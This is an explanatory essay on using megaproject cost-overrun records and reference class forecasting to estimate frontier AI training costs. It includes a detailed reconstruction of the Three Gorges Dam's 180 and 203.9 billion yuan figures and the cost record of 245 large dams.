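# Megaproject Cost Overruns as a Guide to the Cost of Frontier AI Training, and What the Three Gorges Estimates Show

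## How past projects are used to forecast the cost of new ones

A megaproject is a construction project, such as a dam, railway, airport or nuclear power station, that takes years and usually costs billions of dollars. Most megaprojects cost more than their planners expected. Flyvbjerg (2009), in *Survival of the Un-fittest*, found that nine in ten of 258 transport projects in 20 countries had gone over budget. The average overrun was 45 percent for rail, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels and 20 percent for roads. Because estimates are usually too low, several governments now use the records of past projects to correct the estimates for new ones.

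AI companies have started to build on a scale similar to that of megaprojects. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes a very large number of specialised chips linked into a training cluster, and a site with the power and cooling to run them. Forecasters of AI progress have to guess what the chips and sites will cost and when they will be ready, and the record of past construction projects is an obvious place to look for help. That record has to be read carefully, however. The two figures that people quote most often for the Three Gorges Dam in China, 180 and 203 billion yuan, are not an estimate and a final cost, although they are easily mistaken for them.

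### What counts as an overrun

The usual formula is short:

cost overrun = actual cost / estimated cost − 1

*Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), a study by the consultancy Oxford Global Projects for the British Department for Transport, compares each project's actual cost with its estimated cost. The actual cost is the total at completion. The estimate is normally the budget in force when somebody with authority approved the project, known as the decision-to-build estimate. Both have to be at the same price level.

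A hypothetical project shows how much those conditions matter. A company approves a research site at 100 million. Later it adds a building and raises the budget to 130 million. The final bill is 150 million, including 12 million for the added building. Prices rose by 20 percent between approval and completion. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes the company paid for everything at final prices and stated both budgets in approval-date prices.

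| Comparison | Calculation | Overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Final bill against first estimate | 150 / 100 − 1 | +50% |
| The same, without the added building | 138 / 100 − 1 | +38% |
| Final bill against first estimate, inflation removed | 125 / 100 − 1 | +25% |
| The same, without the added building | 115 / 100 − 1 | +15% |
| Final bill against later budget | 150 / 130 − 1 | +15% |
| Final bill against later budget, inflation removed | 125 / 130 − 1 | −4% |

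A critic can correctly say that this project cost about 50 percent more than promised, and the company can correctly say that it came in slightly under budget. The strict overrun is the 15 percent in the fourth row, which compares the final cost with the estimate at approval for the same scope and in the same prices. The fifth row also shows 15 percent, but only by coincidence.

Project spending is spread over several years, so an analyst has to adjust each year's payments for inflation separately, but the yearly records are often missing. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's major roadworks projects* (Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok, 2016) fills such gaps with a standard spending profile. For example, it assumes that a three-year project spends 17, 65 and 18 percent of its total in successive years.

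Changes in scope are harder to adjust for than inflation, and much of the published data doesn't adjust for them. In *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*, De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021) reviewed the British figures and noted that people often name scope change as the main cause of large overruns, but advised against accepting it as an excuse. Unless a project that has grown goes back for approval, its owner still has to find the money, so the budget should allow for possible growth. On that view, the 25 percent in the third row is more useful for forecasting, though the 15 percent is a fairer measure of the estimator's performance.

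Oxford Global Projects measures bias against an estimate that excludes contingency, the reserve planners add for things going wrong. The Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* therefore warns that a measured bias of 20 percent does not necessarily mean the budget fell short by 20 percent, because the reserve may have covered the difference.

The size of a cost overrun depends on which budget is used as the baseline. The Sydney Opera House is often cited as the worst overrun on record, and Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, put its overrun at 1,400 percent, from 7 million to 102 million Australian dollars. They also quote the architect's son, who is not a neutral party, as saying that the published budget was a political figure, an eighth of the real one, and that the true overrun was about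 100 percent.

### The outside view

In *Intuitive Prediction* (a 1977 report, published as a paper in 1979), the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky distinguished two kinds of information that a forecaster can use. Singular information is about the specific case, such as its site, design and contractor, while distributional information is about how similar cases turned out. They argued that people rely heavily on singular information even when they have little of it, and neglect distributional information even when it is readily available. They called this error in planning the planning fallacy.

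Part of the trouble is that many things have to go right. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, so a planner who considers them one at a time will judge each one safe to ignore. But if ten independent mishaps each have a 10 percent chance of happening, there is only a 35 percent chance that none of them happens. Adding a margin seldom helps enough, because people adjust too little from their first estimate. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that forecasters ask "how long do such projects usually last?" instead of listing what could go wrong.

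*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) called the first habit the inside view and the second the outside view. Its best-known illustration, quoted at length in the LessWrong post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, comes from 1976, when Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members estimated that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken from the same stage. The expert said that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. He had not used this knowledge in his own earlier estimate. The team carried on and finished some eight years later.

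The story is weak evidence. Kahneman wrote in McKinsey Quarterly that the outside view's accuracy in this case was surely a fluke, and that the outside view is generally useful for showing roughly where the answer lies. The 40 percent deserve more attention than they usually get, because a reference class, the set of past cases behind an outside view, normally consists of finished projects. It can show how much those projects overran, but not the chance that a project never finishes.

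Kahneman and Tversky also suggested that projects in different technologies can have comparable percentage overruns even when their absolute costs are not comparable, because the percentages depend on how realistically people plan. This matters for a field as new as AI, since people may underestimate the cost of a data centre in the same way they underestimate the cost of a dam.

### Why estimates come in low

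The literature has two main explanations for low cost estimates. One is optimism bias, where planners believe their own low figures. The other is strategic misrepresentation, where promoters understate costs on purpose to win approval or funding. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, expects optimism bias to explain more where political and organisational pressure is low, and strategic misrepresentation to become the main explanation as pressure rises.

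There is good experimental evidence that people underestimate out of honest optimism. In one study that Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo describe, psychology students took 55 days on average to finish a thesis, 22 more than they had predicted. But students are not cost engineers, and Flyvbjerg doubts that a whole profession would make the same innocent mistake for decades without learning from it. The evidence for deliberate understatement comes mostly from interviews and from episodes such as the Sydney Opera House, where the premier of New South Wales told his people to build fast enough that no successor could stop the project. Overrun statistics cannot show which cause is responsible, because both make estimates too low.

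Flyvbjerg rejects a third explanation, technical error, because such errors would scatter around zero and shrink as methods improved, whereas the projects in his data mostly ran over their estimates and the overruns did not shrink in 70 years. But errors that scatter around zero across all proposals can still produce overruns on average among the projects that are funded. If funders favour the projects that look cheapest, they will tend to pick those whose estimates happened to be too low, even if nobody was biased or lying.

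The cause of cost overruns matters less to an outside forecaster than to a government, because a correction based on past results adjusts for the total error, whatever its source. But a promoter who understated the cost on purpose will not want the correction, so Flyvbjerg would have independent reviewers apply it.

### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. Flyvbjerg (2004), in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, sets out three steps:

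1. Choose a reference class of past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be truly comparable.
2. Establish the distribution of their overruns.
3. Place the new project at a suitable point in that distribution.

Flyvbjerg's procedure gives the planner's own judgement less weight than Kahneman and Tversky's did. Theirs started with an expert's intuitive estimate and moved it towards the class average, by an amount that depended on how well such experts usually predict. If an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books of its type average 4,000, and the correlation between such predictions and actual sales is 0.6, the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800. Flyvbjerg treats the new project as an average member of its class by default. He allows a smaller correction only on firm evidence that the planners are better than their predecessors, because optimism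 can re-enter the forecast at step three.

The first official use of this method was in British transport. In 2003 the Treasury told departments that project appraisers were systematically too optimistic and should adjust their figures using data on past projects. The Department for Transport hired Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi to supply the adjustments, and from August 2004 local authorities seeking money for large schemes had to use them. The data covered 172 road projects, 46 rail projects and 34 bridges and tunnels. Only three of the rail projects were British. Flyvbjerg pooled them with the foreign ones after a test showed no significant difference, but a test with so few British cases was very unlikely to detect one.

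### From past overruns to P50 and P80

An uplift is the percentage that a planner adds to an estimate to reach a chosen chance of staying within budget. P50 is the cost that a project has a 50 percent chance of not exceeding, and P80 the cost that it has an 80 percent chance of not exceeding. The Hong Kong study prints its raw numbers, so the derivation is easy to follow. It covers 25 road projects and has usable figures on early cost estimates for 18 of them. Here are the cost overruns of those 18, in percent, from lowest to highest:

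−52, −47, −37, −33, −32, −7, +1, +1, +14, +18, +29, +31, +32, +43, +47, +52, +62, +68

The P50 uplift is the smallest overrun that at least half of the projects did not exceed. With 18 projects, that is the ninth number, +14. The P80 uplift has to cover 80 percent of the projects, or 14.4, so it is the fifteenth number, +47. A new road estimated at 100 million would need a budget of 114 million for a 50 percent chance of staying within it and 147 million for an 80 percent chance. Flyvbjerg and colleagues drew a smoothed curve through the points and got slightly lower uplifts, 13 and 44 percent.

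They also tested the method by leaving out each project in turn and computing the uplifts from the other 17. The P50 budget would have been enough for 9 of the 18 projects and the P80 budget for 14. This is reassuring about the arithmetic, but it is little evidence of whether the next road will resemble these 18. The P80 also depends on the top few values in a short list, so a few more projects could easily move it by ten points.

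All of these figures refer to an early estimate, made when officials first accepted the project. By the time a project was ready for tender, the uplifts had fallen to −1 percent for P50 and +14 percent for P80. Applying an uplift measured at one stage to an estimate made at another brings back the baseline problem.

The British uplifts come from larger classes. The table sets the 2004 values beside those of the 2020 update, for estimates at approval.

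| Project type | P50, 2004 | P80, 2004 | P50, 2020 | P80, 2020 | Mean, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% | 16% | 47% | 22% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% | 19% | 60% | 30% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% | 20% | 62% | 28% |
| IT | – | – | 0% | 50% | 42% |

The rail P50 halved between 2004 and 2020, but this does not prove that railway planners improved. The reference class also grew from 46 projects to 355, and the 2020 analysts removed contingency from the estimates, whereas Flyvbjerg did not know in 2004 how much contingency his budgets contained.

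The first recorded use was on a tram line in Edinburgh in October 2004. The promoter had a base cost of £255 million and added 25 percent for contingency and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Reviewers from the engineering firm Ove Arup applied the rail uplifts to the same base and got £357 million at P50 and £400 million at P80. They thought even these figures were low, because the project was at an earlier stage than the one Flyvbjerg had calculated the uplifts for.

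Which level to use depends on who carries the risk. Flyvbjerg recommended P80 or higher for a single project with no further funds behind it, and P50 for an investor with many projects, whose savings on some can pay for losses on others. De Reyck and colleagues argued that an investor with many projects should budget at the mean instead. In the IT row, half of the 5,303 projects had no overrun, yet the mean overrun was 42 percent because a minority had huge overruns. An investor who budgeted for a hundred such projects at P50 would add nothing to the estimates and run far short of money. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed, and 42 percent probably understates the tail, since the analysts dropped the most extreme 5 percent of cases at each end before averaging.

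The method's accuracy is less certain than its official standing suggests. Oxford Global Projects cites studies of Turkish buildings, British wind farms and a Ugandan dam in which the method beat conventional estimates, but the firm holds Flyvbjerg's database and has an interest in the result. De Reyck and colleagues agreed that the outside view suits early estimates best, but wanted a proper comparison of the 2004 forecasts with the projects' actual costs. They thought newer statistical methods that work task by task might do better where detailed plans exist.

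### Four costs of AI training

Forecasters can use these tools only after defining what they are forecasting, and people use "the cost of training" to mean at least four different quantities. Suppose a company spends $12 billion on a site, including its buildings, power supply, cooling and computers. The computers and their networking account for $8 billion of that. The company trains a model on them for three months of their four-year useful life. Two years later, a competitor matches the model's performance for $100 million.

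Headline writers could report any of four figures as the cost of the same AI model. The AI campus costs $12 billion, and the training cluster costs $8 billion. The amortised cost of the training run, which is the share of the cluster's price equal to the share of its life the run used, is $500 million. The cost of reaching the model's level of performance has fallen to $100 million.

The campus is the part of AI spending that resembles a construction budget. Somebody approves a sum before contractors pour concrete and connect power lines, and the final bill can be compared with the estimate. But a campus is a mixed project, and for those Flyvbjerg advised splitting the budget and giving each part the uplift for its own class. A campus should therefore not simply take the rail or dam figure for the whole budget.

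The cluster is closer to a large purchase, but purchases can overrun too. In the 2020 update, orders for trains and other rail vehicles had a median cost overrun of 30 percent, though this figure comes from only 20 cases, none of them British.

The comparison begins to break down for the amortised cost of a training run, which is the share of money already spent that is assigned to that run. This share changes if the run lasts longer or the chips stay useful for less time, regardless of how construction went. The cost of reaching a given level of performance has no approved budget, so the overrun formula can't be applied. That cost tends to fall as chips and methods improve, so forecasting it means extending a trend, and adding a megaproject uplift would be a mistake.

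## The Three Gorges Dam: what 180 and 203 billion yuan refer to

The Three Gorges Dam spans the Yangtze River in Hubei province, central China. It controls floods, makes the river easier to navigate and contains the world's largest power station by capacity, at 22.5 gigawatts. The project displaced more than 1.2 million people. A state-owned company, the China Three Gorges Project Corporation, began work in 1993 and had the 26 originally planned generators running in 2008.

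The 1994 budget for the Three Gorges Dam was 203.9 billion yuan. The project's managers later forecast a lower cost of 180 billion, mainly because inflation had been lower than planners had assumed. One widely read online encyclopedia gives the construction cost as 203 billion yuan in the box at the top of its article, and the government's estimate as 180 billion further down. Readers who compare the two figures will get their order wrong and conclude that the dam ran 13 percent over its estimate.

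The dollar conversions in the article help trace the two numbers. The article gives 180 billion yuan as $22.5 billion, and the company's general manager gave the same two figures in 2006. It gives 203 billion yuan as $31.765 billion, or about 6.4 yuan to the dollar. The yuan did not reach that rate until 2011, so somebody made the conversion long after 1994. No official spending total comes to 203 billion yuan, and the number looks like the 1994 budget with its last digit missing.

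### Static and dynamic cost

Chinese project accounts state costs in two ways. Static cost uses prices from a fixed date, which for Three Gorges was the end of May 1993, according to TravelChinaGuide's *Three Gorges Dam Cost*. Dynamic cost adds price rises and interest during construction. Suppose a lock gate would cost 100 million yuan at 1993 prices, but contractors built it after prices had risen by half. Its static cost would be 100 million yuan, and its dynamic cost would be 150 million, plus interest on any money borrowed to pay for it.

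In the listing announcement for its 2002 bonds, China Three Gorges Project Corporation told investors that it ran the project on the principle of "static control, dynamic management", meaning that it tried to hold the work to the fixed-price budget and let the total move with prices and interest. News reports in English often blur the distinction between the fixed-price budget and that total. Xinhua, the state news agency, called a dynamic figure "inflation-adjusted" in *Three Gorges project running well* (2007). The term suggests that inflation had been removed, but the figure included it.

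The table lists the main figures in date order. "Works" means the dam, power stations and ship locks.

| Date | Given by | Billion yuan | Kind of figure | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Zou Jiahua, vice premier | 57 | Estimate, probably static | Whole project, reportedly with transmission lines |
| About 1994 | Official budget | about 90 | Static budget | Works and resettlement |
| 1994 | Official budget | 203.9 | Dynamic budget | Works and resettlement |
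| October 2000 | Lu Youmei, general manager | at most 180 | Dynamic forecast | Works and resettlement |
| Spring 2006 | Li Yongan, his successor | at most 180 | Dynamic forecast | Works and resettlement |
| End of 2008 | Wang Xiaofeng, government project office | 122.9 | Static spending so far | Works, resettlement and transmission |
| End of 2008 | Wang Xiaofeng | 181.5 | Dynamic spending so far | Works, resettlement and transmission |
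| September 2009 | Lu Chun, same office | 184.9 | Dynamic spending so far | Works, resettlement and transmission |
| September 2009 | Newspaper report | 254.2 | Mistaken sum | Resettlement counted twice |
| End of 2011 | National Audit Office | 207.9 | Dynamic spending so far | Works, resettlement and transmission |
| After the final audit | Travel site | 135 | Revised static budget | Works, resettlement and transmission |
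| After the final audit | Travel site | 249 | Revised dynamic budget | Works, resettlement and transmission |
| 2020 | Government website | over 200 | Rounded total | Not stated |

Officials seldom spelled out the scope of their figures, so several entries in the last column are inferences from the arithmetic below.

### From 57 billion to 203.9 billion

China's National People's Congress approved the dam in April 1992. Zou Jiahua told the delegates that it would cost 57 billion yuan, according to Shanghai Daily's *Three Gorges Dam goes way over budget*, which gave no price basis. The figure was probably static, because the dynamic budget two years later was more than three times as large. The campaign group Probe International, which has long opposed the dam, has written that the original budget included transmission lines.

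Water Power Magazine put a later, more detailed budget at $10.85 billion without interest or inflation, of which $6.04 billion was for the works and the rest for resettlement. At the exchange rate of the time, about 8.28 yuan to the dollar, that is 90 billion yuan, with 50 billion for the works and 40 billion for resettlement.

The dynamic budget of 203.9 billion yuan appears to be this same budget with inflation and interest added, and a later audit supports this reading. South China Morning Post's *Three Gorges contractors overpaid 488m yuan, auditor finds* (2007) reported that the National Audit Office expected the dynamic cost to be 78 billion yuan, 35 billion less than the 1994 estimate. The 1994 estimate was therefore about 113 billion. It must have covered only the works, not the whole project, because the company had already spent 126 billion yuan by the spring of 2006. The 113 billion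 is 2.26 times the static 50 billion for the works, and the 203.9 billion is 2.27 times the static 90 billion for works and resettlement together. Such a close match would be unlikely if the 203.9 billion also included transmission lines.

So for every yuan of work, the planners allowed another 1.27 yuan for inflation and interest. The 17-year schedule makes such a large allowance plausible. If the company spent the money evenly, the average yuan would be spent after eight and a half years, and costs that grow by 10 percent a year multiply by about 2.25 in that time. Li Yongan later said that the planners had expected prices to rise by 5 to 10 percent a year. With interest added, that assumption would produce roughly the planners' multiplier of 2.27.

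### The forecast of 180 billion

Two general managers, speaking more than five years apart, gave the lower figure. In China Online's *Three Gorges dam project costing US$2.89 billion less than expected, overseer says*, Lu Youmei said the total would be no more than 180 billion yuan, compared with the 203.9 billion expected in 1994. Li Yongan repeated the figure in Xinhua's *Foreign estimates of Three Gorges costs ‘wrong’, official*, in response to foreign press reports that the dam would cost $40 billion to $50 billion.

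Li attributed most of the 23.9 billion yuan reduction to prices, which had fallen in recent years instead of rising by 5 to 10 percent. He estimated that this had saved more than 14 billion yuan. He also credited low interest rates and strict financial management. Li had an obvious interest in presenting the project as under budget, but his explanation gives his company less credit than it might have claimed. Builders do not control inflation, so a saving from falling prices is not evidence that they estimated the work well.

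The archive that preserves both reports incorrectly dates Li's statement to 3 May 2000 and Lu's to 13 May 2006, so it is easy to get the history of this forecast wrong.

Li cannot have spoken in 2000. He said the dam had generated more than 100 billion kilowatt-hours, but its first generator did not start until July 2003. China Three Gorges Project Corporation's 2004 bond report puts the total at 47.7 billion by the end of 2004. The dam generated another 49.1 billion in 2005, so it passed 100 billion early in 2006. Li also said the company had spent 126 billion yuan. Probe International's *China’s official media reports Three Gorges dam investment and resettlement figures* (2000) gives spending up to January 2000 as only $5.65 billion, or about 47 billion yuan. His figures use an exchange rate of 8.0 yuan to the dollar, which also fits 2006 and not 2000.

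Lu's figures convert at 8.28 yuan to the dollar, the rate that held until mid-2005. He spoke on 25 October, nearly eight years after work started in 1993, which suggests the year was 2000. He also mentioned a 3 billion yuan bond issue planned for the following year, and China Three Gorges Project Corporation's 2002 bond report lists one of that size among its 2001 bonds. The same report names Lu as the company's legal representative, while the 2004 report names Li.

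The archive probably swapped the dates on the two stories. Li made his remarks on a Friday, and the date now on Lu's story, 12 May 2006, was a Friday, so it fits Li's story almost exactly. But swapping the dates back does not fully correct the record, because nobody could have reported in May 2000 what Lu said the following October.

The corrected order shows that 180 billion yuan was Lu's forecast of the final cost, made when about a third of that amount had been spent. According to Water Power Magazine, the project had cost about $7.63 billion, or 63 billion yuan, by the end of 2000. By then Lu knew what inflation had been in the 1990s, which the planners of 1994 could not have known.

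### What the project actually cost

By the end of 2008 the project had used 181.5 billion yuan in dynamic terms and 122.9 billion in static terms, according to Xinhua's *China spent US$26.5B on Three Gorges Project* (2009). The 181.5 billion has a wider scope than the 180 billion forecast, so the small gap between them does not show that the forecast was nearly right. Spending at that date included 64.6 billion yuan on construction, 68.6 billion on resettlement and 15.2 billion on financing, which comes to 148.4 billion. Adding the 34.4 billion spent on transmission lines brings the sum to 182.8 billion, within 1 percent of the reported total.

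In September 2009 Lu Chun, an official in the government's Three Gorges office, gave the cost as 184.9 billion yuan and said this was within the budget. Xinhua's *Three Gorges Project spending within budget* (2009) noted that he "didn't elaborate". Lu also said resettlement had cost 69.3 billion yuan. Shanghai Daily added this to the 184.9 billion, for a total of 254.2 billion.

That total counts resettlement twice. The spending to the end of 2008 already included 68.6 billion yuan for resettlement, and Lu Chun's figure for spending nine months later was only 3.4 billion higher. The National Audit Office later put all investment up to the end of 2011 at 207.9 billion yuan, and cumulative spending could not have fallen from 254.2 billion to 207.9 billion in two years.

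The 207.9 billion comes from the office's audit of the project's final accounts, carried out between June 2011 and February 2012 and published in June 2013. It is the best official figure for the project's cost, but it omits anything spent after 2011, including some of the cost of a ship lift that was then unfinished. *Funds misused in Three Gorges Project* (2013), the state news agency Xinhua's report on the audit, also called 180 billion yuan the project's "planned budget". This is much the same mistake as the encyclopedia's, because the figure was a forecast from the middle of construction, not the original budget. The two figures in that report imply an overrun of about 15 percent, most or all of which comes from the transmission lines.

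The auditors also found waste and misuse, but too little to change these comparisons. Mismanagement had added 808 million yuan to the construction cost, or about 0.4 percent of the total. Shanghai Daily's *$45.5 million of Three Gorges relocation fund misused* (2013) reported that officials had misused 279 million yuan of resettlement money, mostly on unrelated projects and administrative fees. Irregularities in contracts and financial management involved a larger sum, 6.7 billion yuan, but those payments may still have been for necessary work.

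TravelChinaGuide, a travel site and so a weak source for a public audit, attributes two other figures to the final audit, a static cost of 135 billion yuan and a dynamic cost of 249 billion. Both are almost certainly revised budgets, not what the dam cost. At the end of 2008 Wang Xiaofeng said the project had used 91 percent of its budget. Dividing the static spending of 122.9 billion by 0.91 gives 135 billion, so 135 billion was the static budget. The 249 billion is 41 billion more than the actual investment the auditors found, and the site's notes define dynamic investment as the estimated investment the project needed.

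The breakdown on the same site suggests that most of the unspent 41 billion yuan came from the allowance for the works. It divides the 249 billion into 126.4 billion for the works, 36.5 billion for transmission and 85.7 billion for resettlement. If resettlement used its whole allowance and transmission cost the reported 34.4 billion, about 88 billion of the 207.9 billion remains for the works, 38 billion less than their allowance. That is much closer to the 78 billion that auditors expected in 2007 than to the allowance, but it is still about 10 billion higher, so the late forecast for the works may itself have been too low.

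When the government announced the project's formal completion in November 2020, it gave the cost as "over 200 billion yuan", according to CGTN's *Three Gorges Project gets 'completion acceptance'* (2020). This is consistent with the audited figure but less precise.

### How large the overrun was

Comparing the outcome with the 1994 budget requires subtracting the cost of the transmission lines from the audited total, which leaves about 173 billion yuan for works and resettlement. The table shows this and other possible comparisons, not all of them reasonable.

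| Comparison | Calculation | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 budget against later forecast | 203 / 180 − 1 | +13% | Nothing useful, since neither is a final cost |
| Later forecast against 1994 budget | 180 / 203.9 − 1 | −12% | The saving that managers expected |
| Spending against 1994 budget, without transmission | 173 / 203.9 − 1 | −15% | The saving in money actually spent, including the effects of inflation and interest |
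| Revised static budget against original, without transmission | 103 / 90 − 1 | +14% | Growth in the budget at fixed prices |
| Total spending against the 1992 figure | 207.9 / 57 − 1 | +265% | Growth since the legislature's approval, including inflation and interest |
| Revised static budget against the 1992 figure | 135 / 57 − 1 | +137% | Growth since approval with most inflation removed, if both figures include transmission |

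The dam cost 15 percent less than its 1994 budget in the money of the day, although its static budget, which is in fixed prices, grew by 14 percent, from 90 billion yuan to 103 billion. Low inflation more than offset that growth, as the multiplier for inflation and interest fell from 2.27 to about 1.68 (173 billion divided by 103 billion).

The 14 percent is the closest available figure for the overrun at constant scope and prices. But it compares two budgets, and static spending may have ended below the revised one. If the company underspent the revised budget by 5 percent, for example, the overrun would be about 9 percent. All of the growth was in resettlement, whose static budget rose by about a third, from 40 billion to 53 billion yuan. The static budget for the works stayed at 50 billion.

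Using 1994 as the baseline also favours the project. Overruns are normally measured from the decision to build, which the legislature made in 1992, when the estimate was 57 billion yuan. Measured from that estimate, the static cost rose by 137 percent. Inflation between the two price dates explains some of this increase, but Chinese prices rose far less than that in the early 1990s. Most of the increase must have come from a larger project or an estimate that was too low, and it happened largely before the main construction began. A full adjustment would require the price date and exact scope of the 57 billion yuan estimate.

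Forecasters should therefore use the cost growth since 1992 to judge how far to trust a project's first public figure. The growth since 1994 is more informative about a detailed budget for a project already under way, and applying that small overrun to an estimate as early as the 1992 one would be a mistake.

### The schedule

The company planned to build the dam in three phases over 17 years. In the first, from 1993 to 1997, it would prepare the site and close off the river. In the second, from 1998 to 2003, it would start the first generators and open the ship locks. In the third, ending in 2009, it would get all 26 generators running and finish construction.

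The project met or beat these dates. Workers closed off the river on 8 November 1997, and the first generator started in July 2003. The 14 generators on the north side were running by September 2005, a year early. The last of the 26 started at the end of October 2008, just under 16 years after the start of 1993, which was about 7 percent less time than planned.

The reservoir did not reach its design level of 175 metres until October 2010. Six more generators, in an underground power station, were added after the original design, and the last was ready in May 2012. Because this was a change in scope, it does not make the original project three years late. State auditors examined the underground station separately and put its final accounts at 7.1 billion yuan, according to Shanghai Daily's *Auditors find more Three Gorges problems*. The 207.9 billion probably does not include that sum, but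 even if it does, the comparison with the 1994 budget would change by only a few percentage points.

The ship lift is harder to classify. In 2009 officials expected it to be ready in 2014, and builders completed it in 2015, a year later than that forecast. If it counts as part of the works that the company had promised for 2009, it was six years late. The government did not formally accept the whole project until November 2020, but that date marks the end of paperwork and inspections. The dam had been generating power for 17 years by then.

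So whether the dam was finished on schedule depends on what counts as "finished", much as the cost comparison depends on the baseline. The generators, which were completed early, are the fairest test because the original plan gave a number and a date for them.

### Costs that the accounts leave out

Critics of the dam think the official figures are all far too low. The Chinese journalist Dai Qing has suggested the true cost could be as high as 600 billion yuan, according to Probe International's *The Chinese government is not telling the whole truth about the cost* (2009). In her account, financial experts warned in 1989 that the dam would cost 590 billion yuan, and officials gave the legislature an estimate a tenth that size to win approval. The official budget then rose to 75 billion, 120 billion and finally 184 billion.

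This resembles the strategic misrepresentation that Flyvbjerg describes in other countries, and a promoter facing a doubtful legislature had a reason to give a low number. But the sequence of estimates does not prove misrepresentation. The 57 billion was probably in fixed prices, while the 184 billion included inflation and interest, so some of the increase comes from a difference in what the figures count. Probe International gives no breakdown of the 590 billion or the 600 billion, so neither can be checked against the accounts.

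One of its more specific objections is that the government stopped counting transmission lines as part of the dam. The 203.9 billion yuan budget and the 180 billion yuan forecast do seem to exclude the lines, but the later spending totals seem to include them, since they are too large to make sense otherwise.

Another is that the government would have to spend a further 100 billion yuan over ten years on social and environmental problems caused by the dam, a figure that Probe International takes from the Chinese financial magazine Caijing. Officials acknowledged the problems, but not necessarily the amount. In March 2009 they were still working on long-term programmes to support resettled people, protect the environment and prevent geological disasters. Adding the 100 billion to the audited total gives about 308 billion yuan. This is a reasonable rough estimate of what the dam cost China,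 but it mixes past spending with a forecast.

The dynamic total also leaves out a financing cost that electricity users bore. The government charged users across the country a levy of 0.003 yuan per kilowatt-hour, later raised to 0.004 and, in the areas that benefited most, 0.007. The company expected the levy to raise about 103 billion yuan between 1993 and 2009, and it paid no interest on the money. If it had borrowed the same amount in equal yearly instalments at 5 percent, the interest would have come to roughly 50 billion yuan by 2009.

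None of these omissions changes the overrun in a simple way. A cost that is missing from both the budget and the final accounts makes the dam look cheaper than it was without affecting the percentage overrun. To measure an overrun that includes the environmental programmes, for example, an analyst would have to know what the planners expected to spend on them.

Cost-benefit analysis is supposed to count such costs before a project is built. Canadian consultants prepared a feasibility study of this kind for Three Gorges, but a critique published by Probe International (2009) argued that the study's detailed calculations were incomplete and relied on weak assumptions. The critique also objected that nobody had first made a development plan for the whole Yangtze basin.

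Morimoto and Hope (2003), in *Applying a CBA model to the Three Gorges Project in China*, used a different method while the dam was under construction. Their model covers the main economic, environmental and social effects. It uses a range of values for each uncertain quantity and produces a range of results for the project's net present value, which is its discounted benefits minus its discounted costs. Unlike a single total, this method can show which uncertainties matter most.

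Checking the construction cost in a model like this against the outcome requires a figure with the same price basis and scope. For inputs in constant 1993 prices, the right comparison is about 103 billion yuan for works and resettlement, or 50 billion for the works alone if the model treats resettlement as a separate cost. Both are budget figures, but they are the nearest available. Against the 173 billion in money of the day, an accurate forecast of 103 billion would look about 40 percent too low, entirely because of inflation and interest.

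## Large dams: the record of 245 projects, and where Three Gorges falls in it

At fixed prices, the budget for the Three Gorges Dam grew by 14 percent from the 1994 figure and by up to 137 percent from the 1992 figure. *Should we build more large dams?* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2014) provides the main evidence on whether either increase is unusual for a large dam. It compares the planned and actual costs of 245 dams in 65 countries.

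### The sample and the cost rules

A large dam, by the international definition, has a wall more than 15 metres high, and about 45,000 exist. Ansar and colleagues included every large dam for which they could find cost and schedule records they considered reliable, rather than a random sample. The records came from the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank, the World Commission on Dams and three American government agencies. The 245 dams date from 1934 to 2007 and cost a total of $353 billion in 2010 prices. Of these, 186 generate hydropower, and the other 59 serve irrigation, flood control or water supply.

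The sample leans towards very big dams. About 300 dams worldwide count as "major" because of their height, volume or reservoir size. The sample includes 26, or 9 percent, of these, but only about 0.5 percent of other large dams. It is therefore a poor guide to ordinary dams but a better one to megaprojects.

Ansar and colleagues measured each overrun against the estimate at the decision to build, in local currency and at that year's prices. The costs include land, resettlement, design, management, construction and equipment, but not interest, later environmental repairs or the value of the flooded land.

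### Typical and extreme overruns

The table shows their results beside those for a later, larger group of dams. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2019) assembled the second group for a public inquiry into Muskrat Falls, a Canadian hydroelectric project. They kept only the hydroelectric dams from the first group and added more, for a total of 274. The two groups overlap heavily and come from the same researchers, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

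| | 245 large dams | 274 hydroelectric dams |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost overrun | 96% | 96% |
| Median cost overrun | 27% | 32% |
| Share over budget | about 75% | 77% |
| P50 uplift | 26% | 34% |
| P80 uplift | 99% | 104% |
| Average schedule overrun | 44% | 42% |
| Median schedule overrun | 27% | 27% |
| Share late | about 80% | 80% |

In the larger group, 52 percent of the dams overran by no more than 40 percent, and about 80 percent by no more than 100 percent. So a planner who wants an 80 percent chance of staying within budget has to double the estimate. Ansar and colleagues adjusted the official estimates for the Diamer-Bhasha dam in Pakistan to this 80 percent level (P80), which raised the cost from 894 billion to 1,788 billion rupees and the schedule from ten years to nearly 17.

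The average overrun is about three times the median because a dam can come in at most 100 percent under budget, while there is no limit to how far it can go over. Among the hydroelectric dams, the best result was 47 percent under budget and the worst was 5,142 percent over, at Višegrad in the former Yugoslavia. If Višegrad is also among the 245, as seems almost certain, it accounts for 21 of the 96 percentage points in the average. The worst tenth of the dams all cost more than triple their budgets and together account for at least 40 points.

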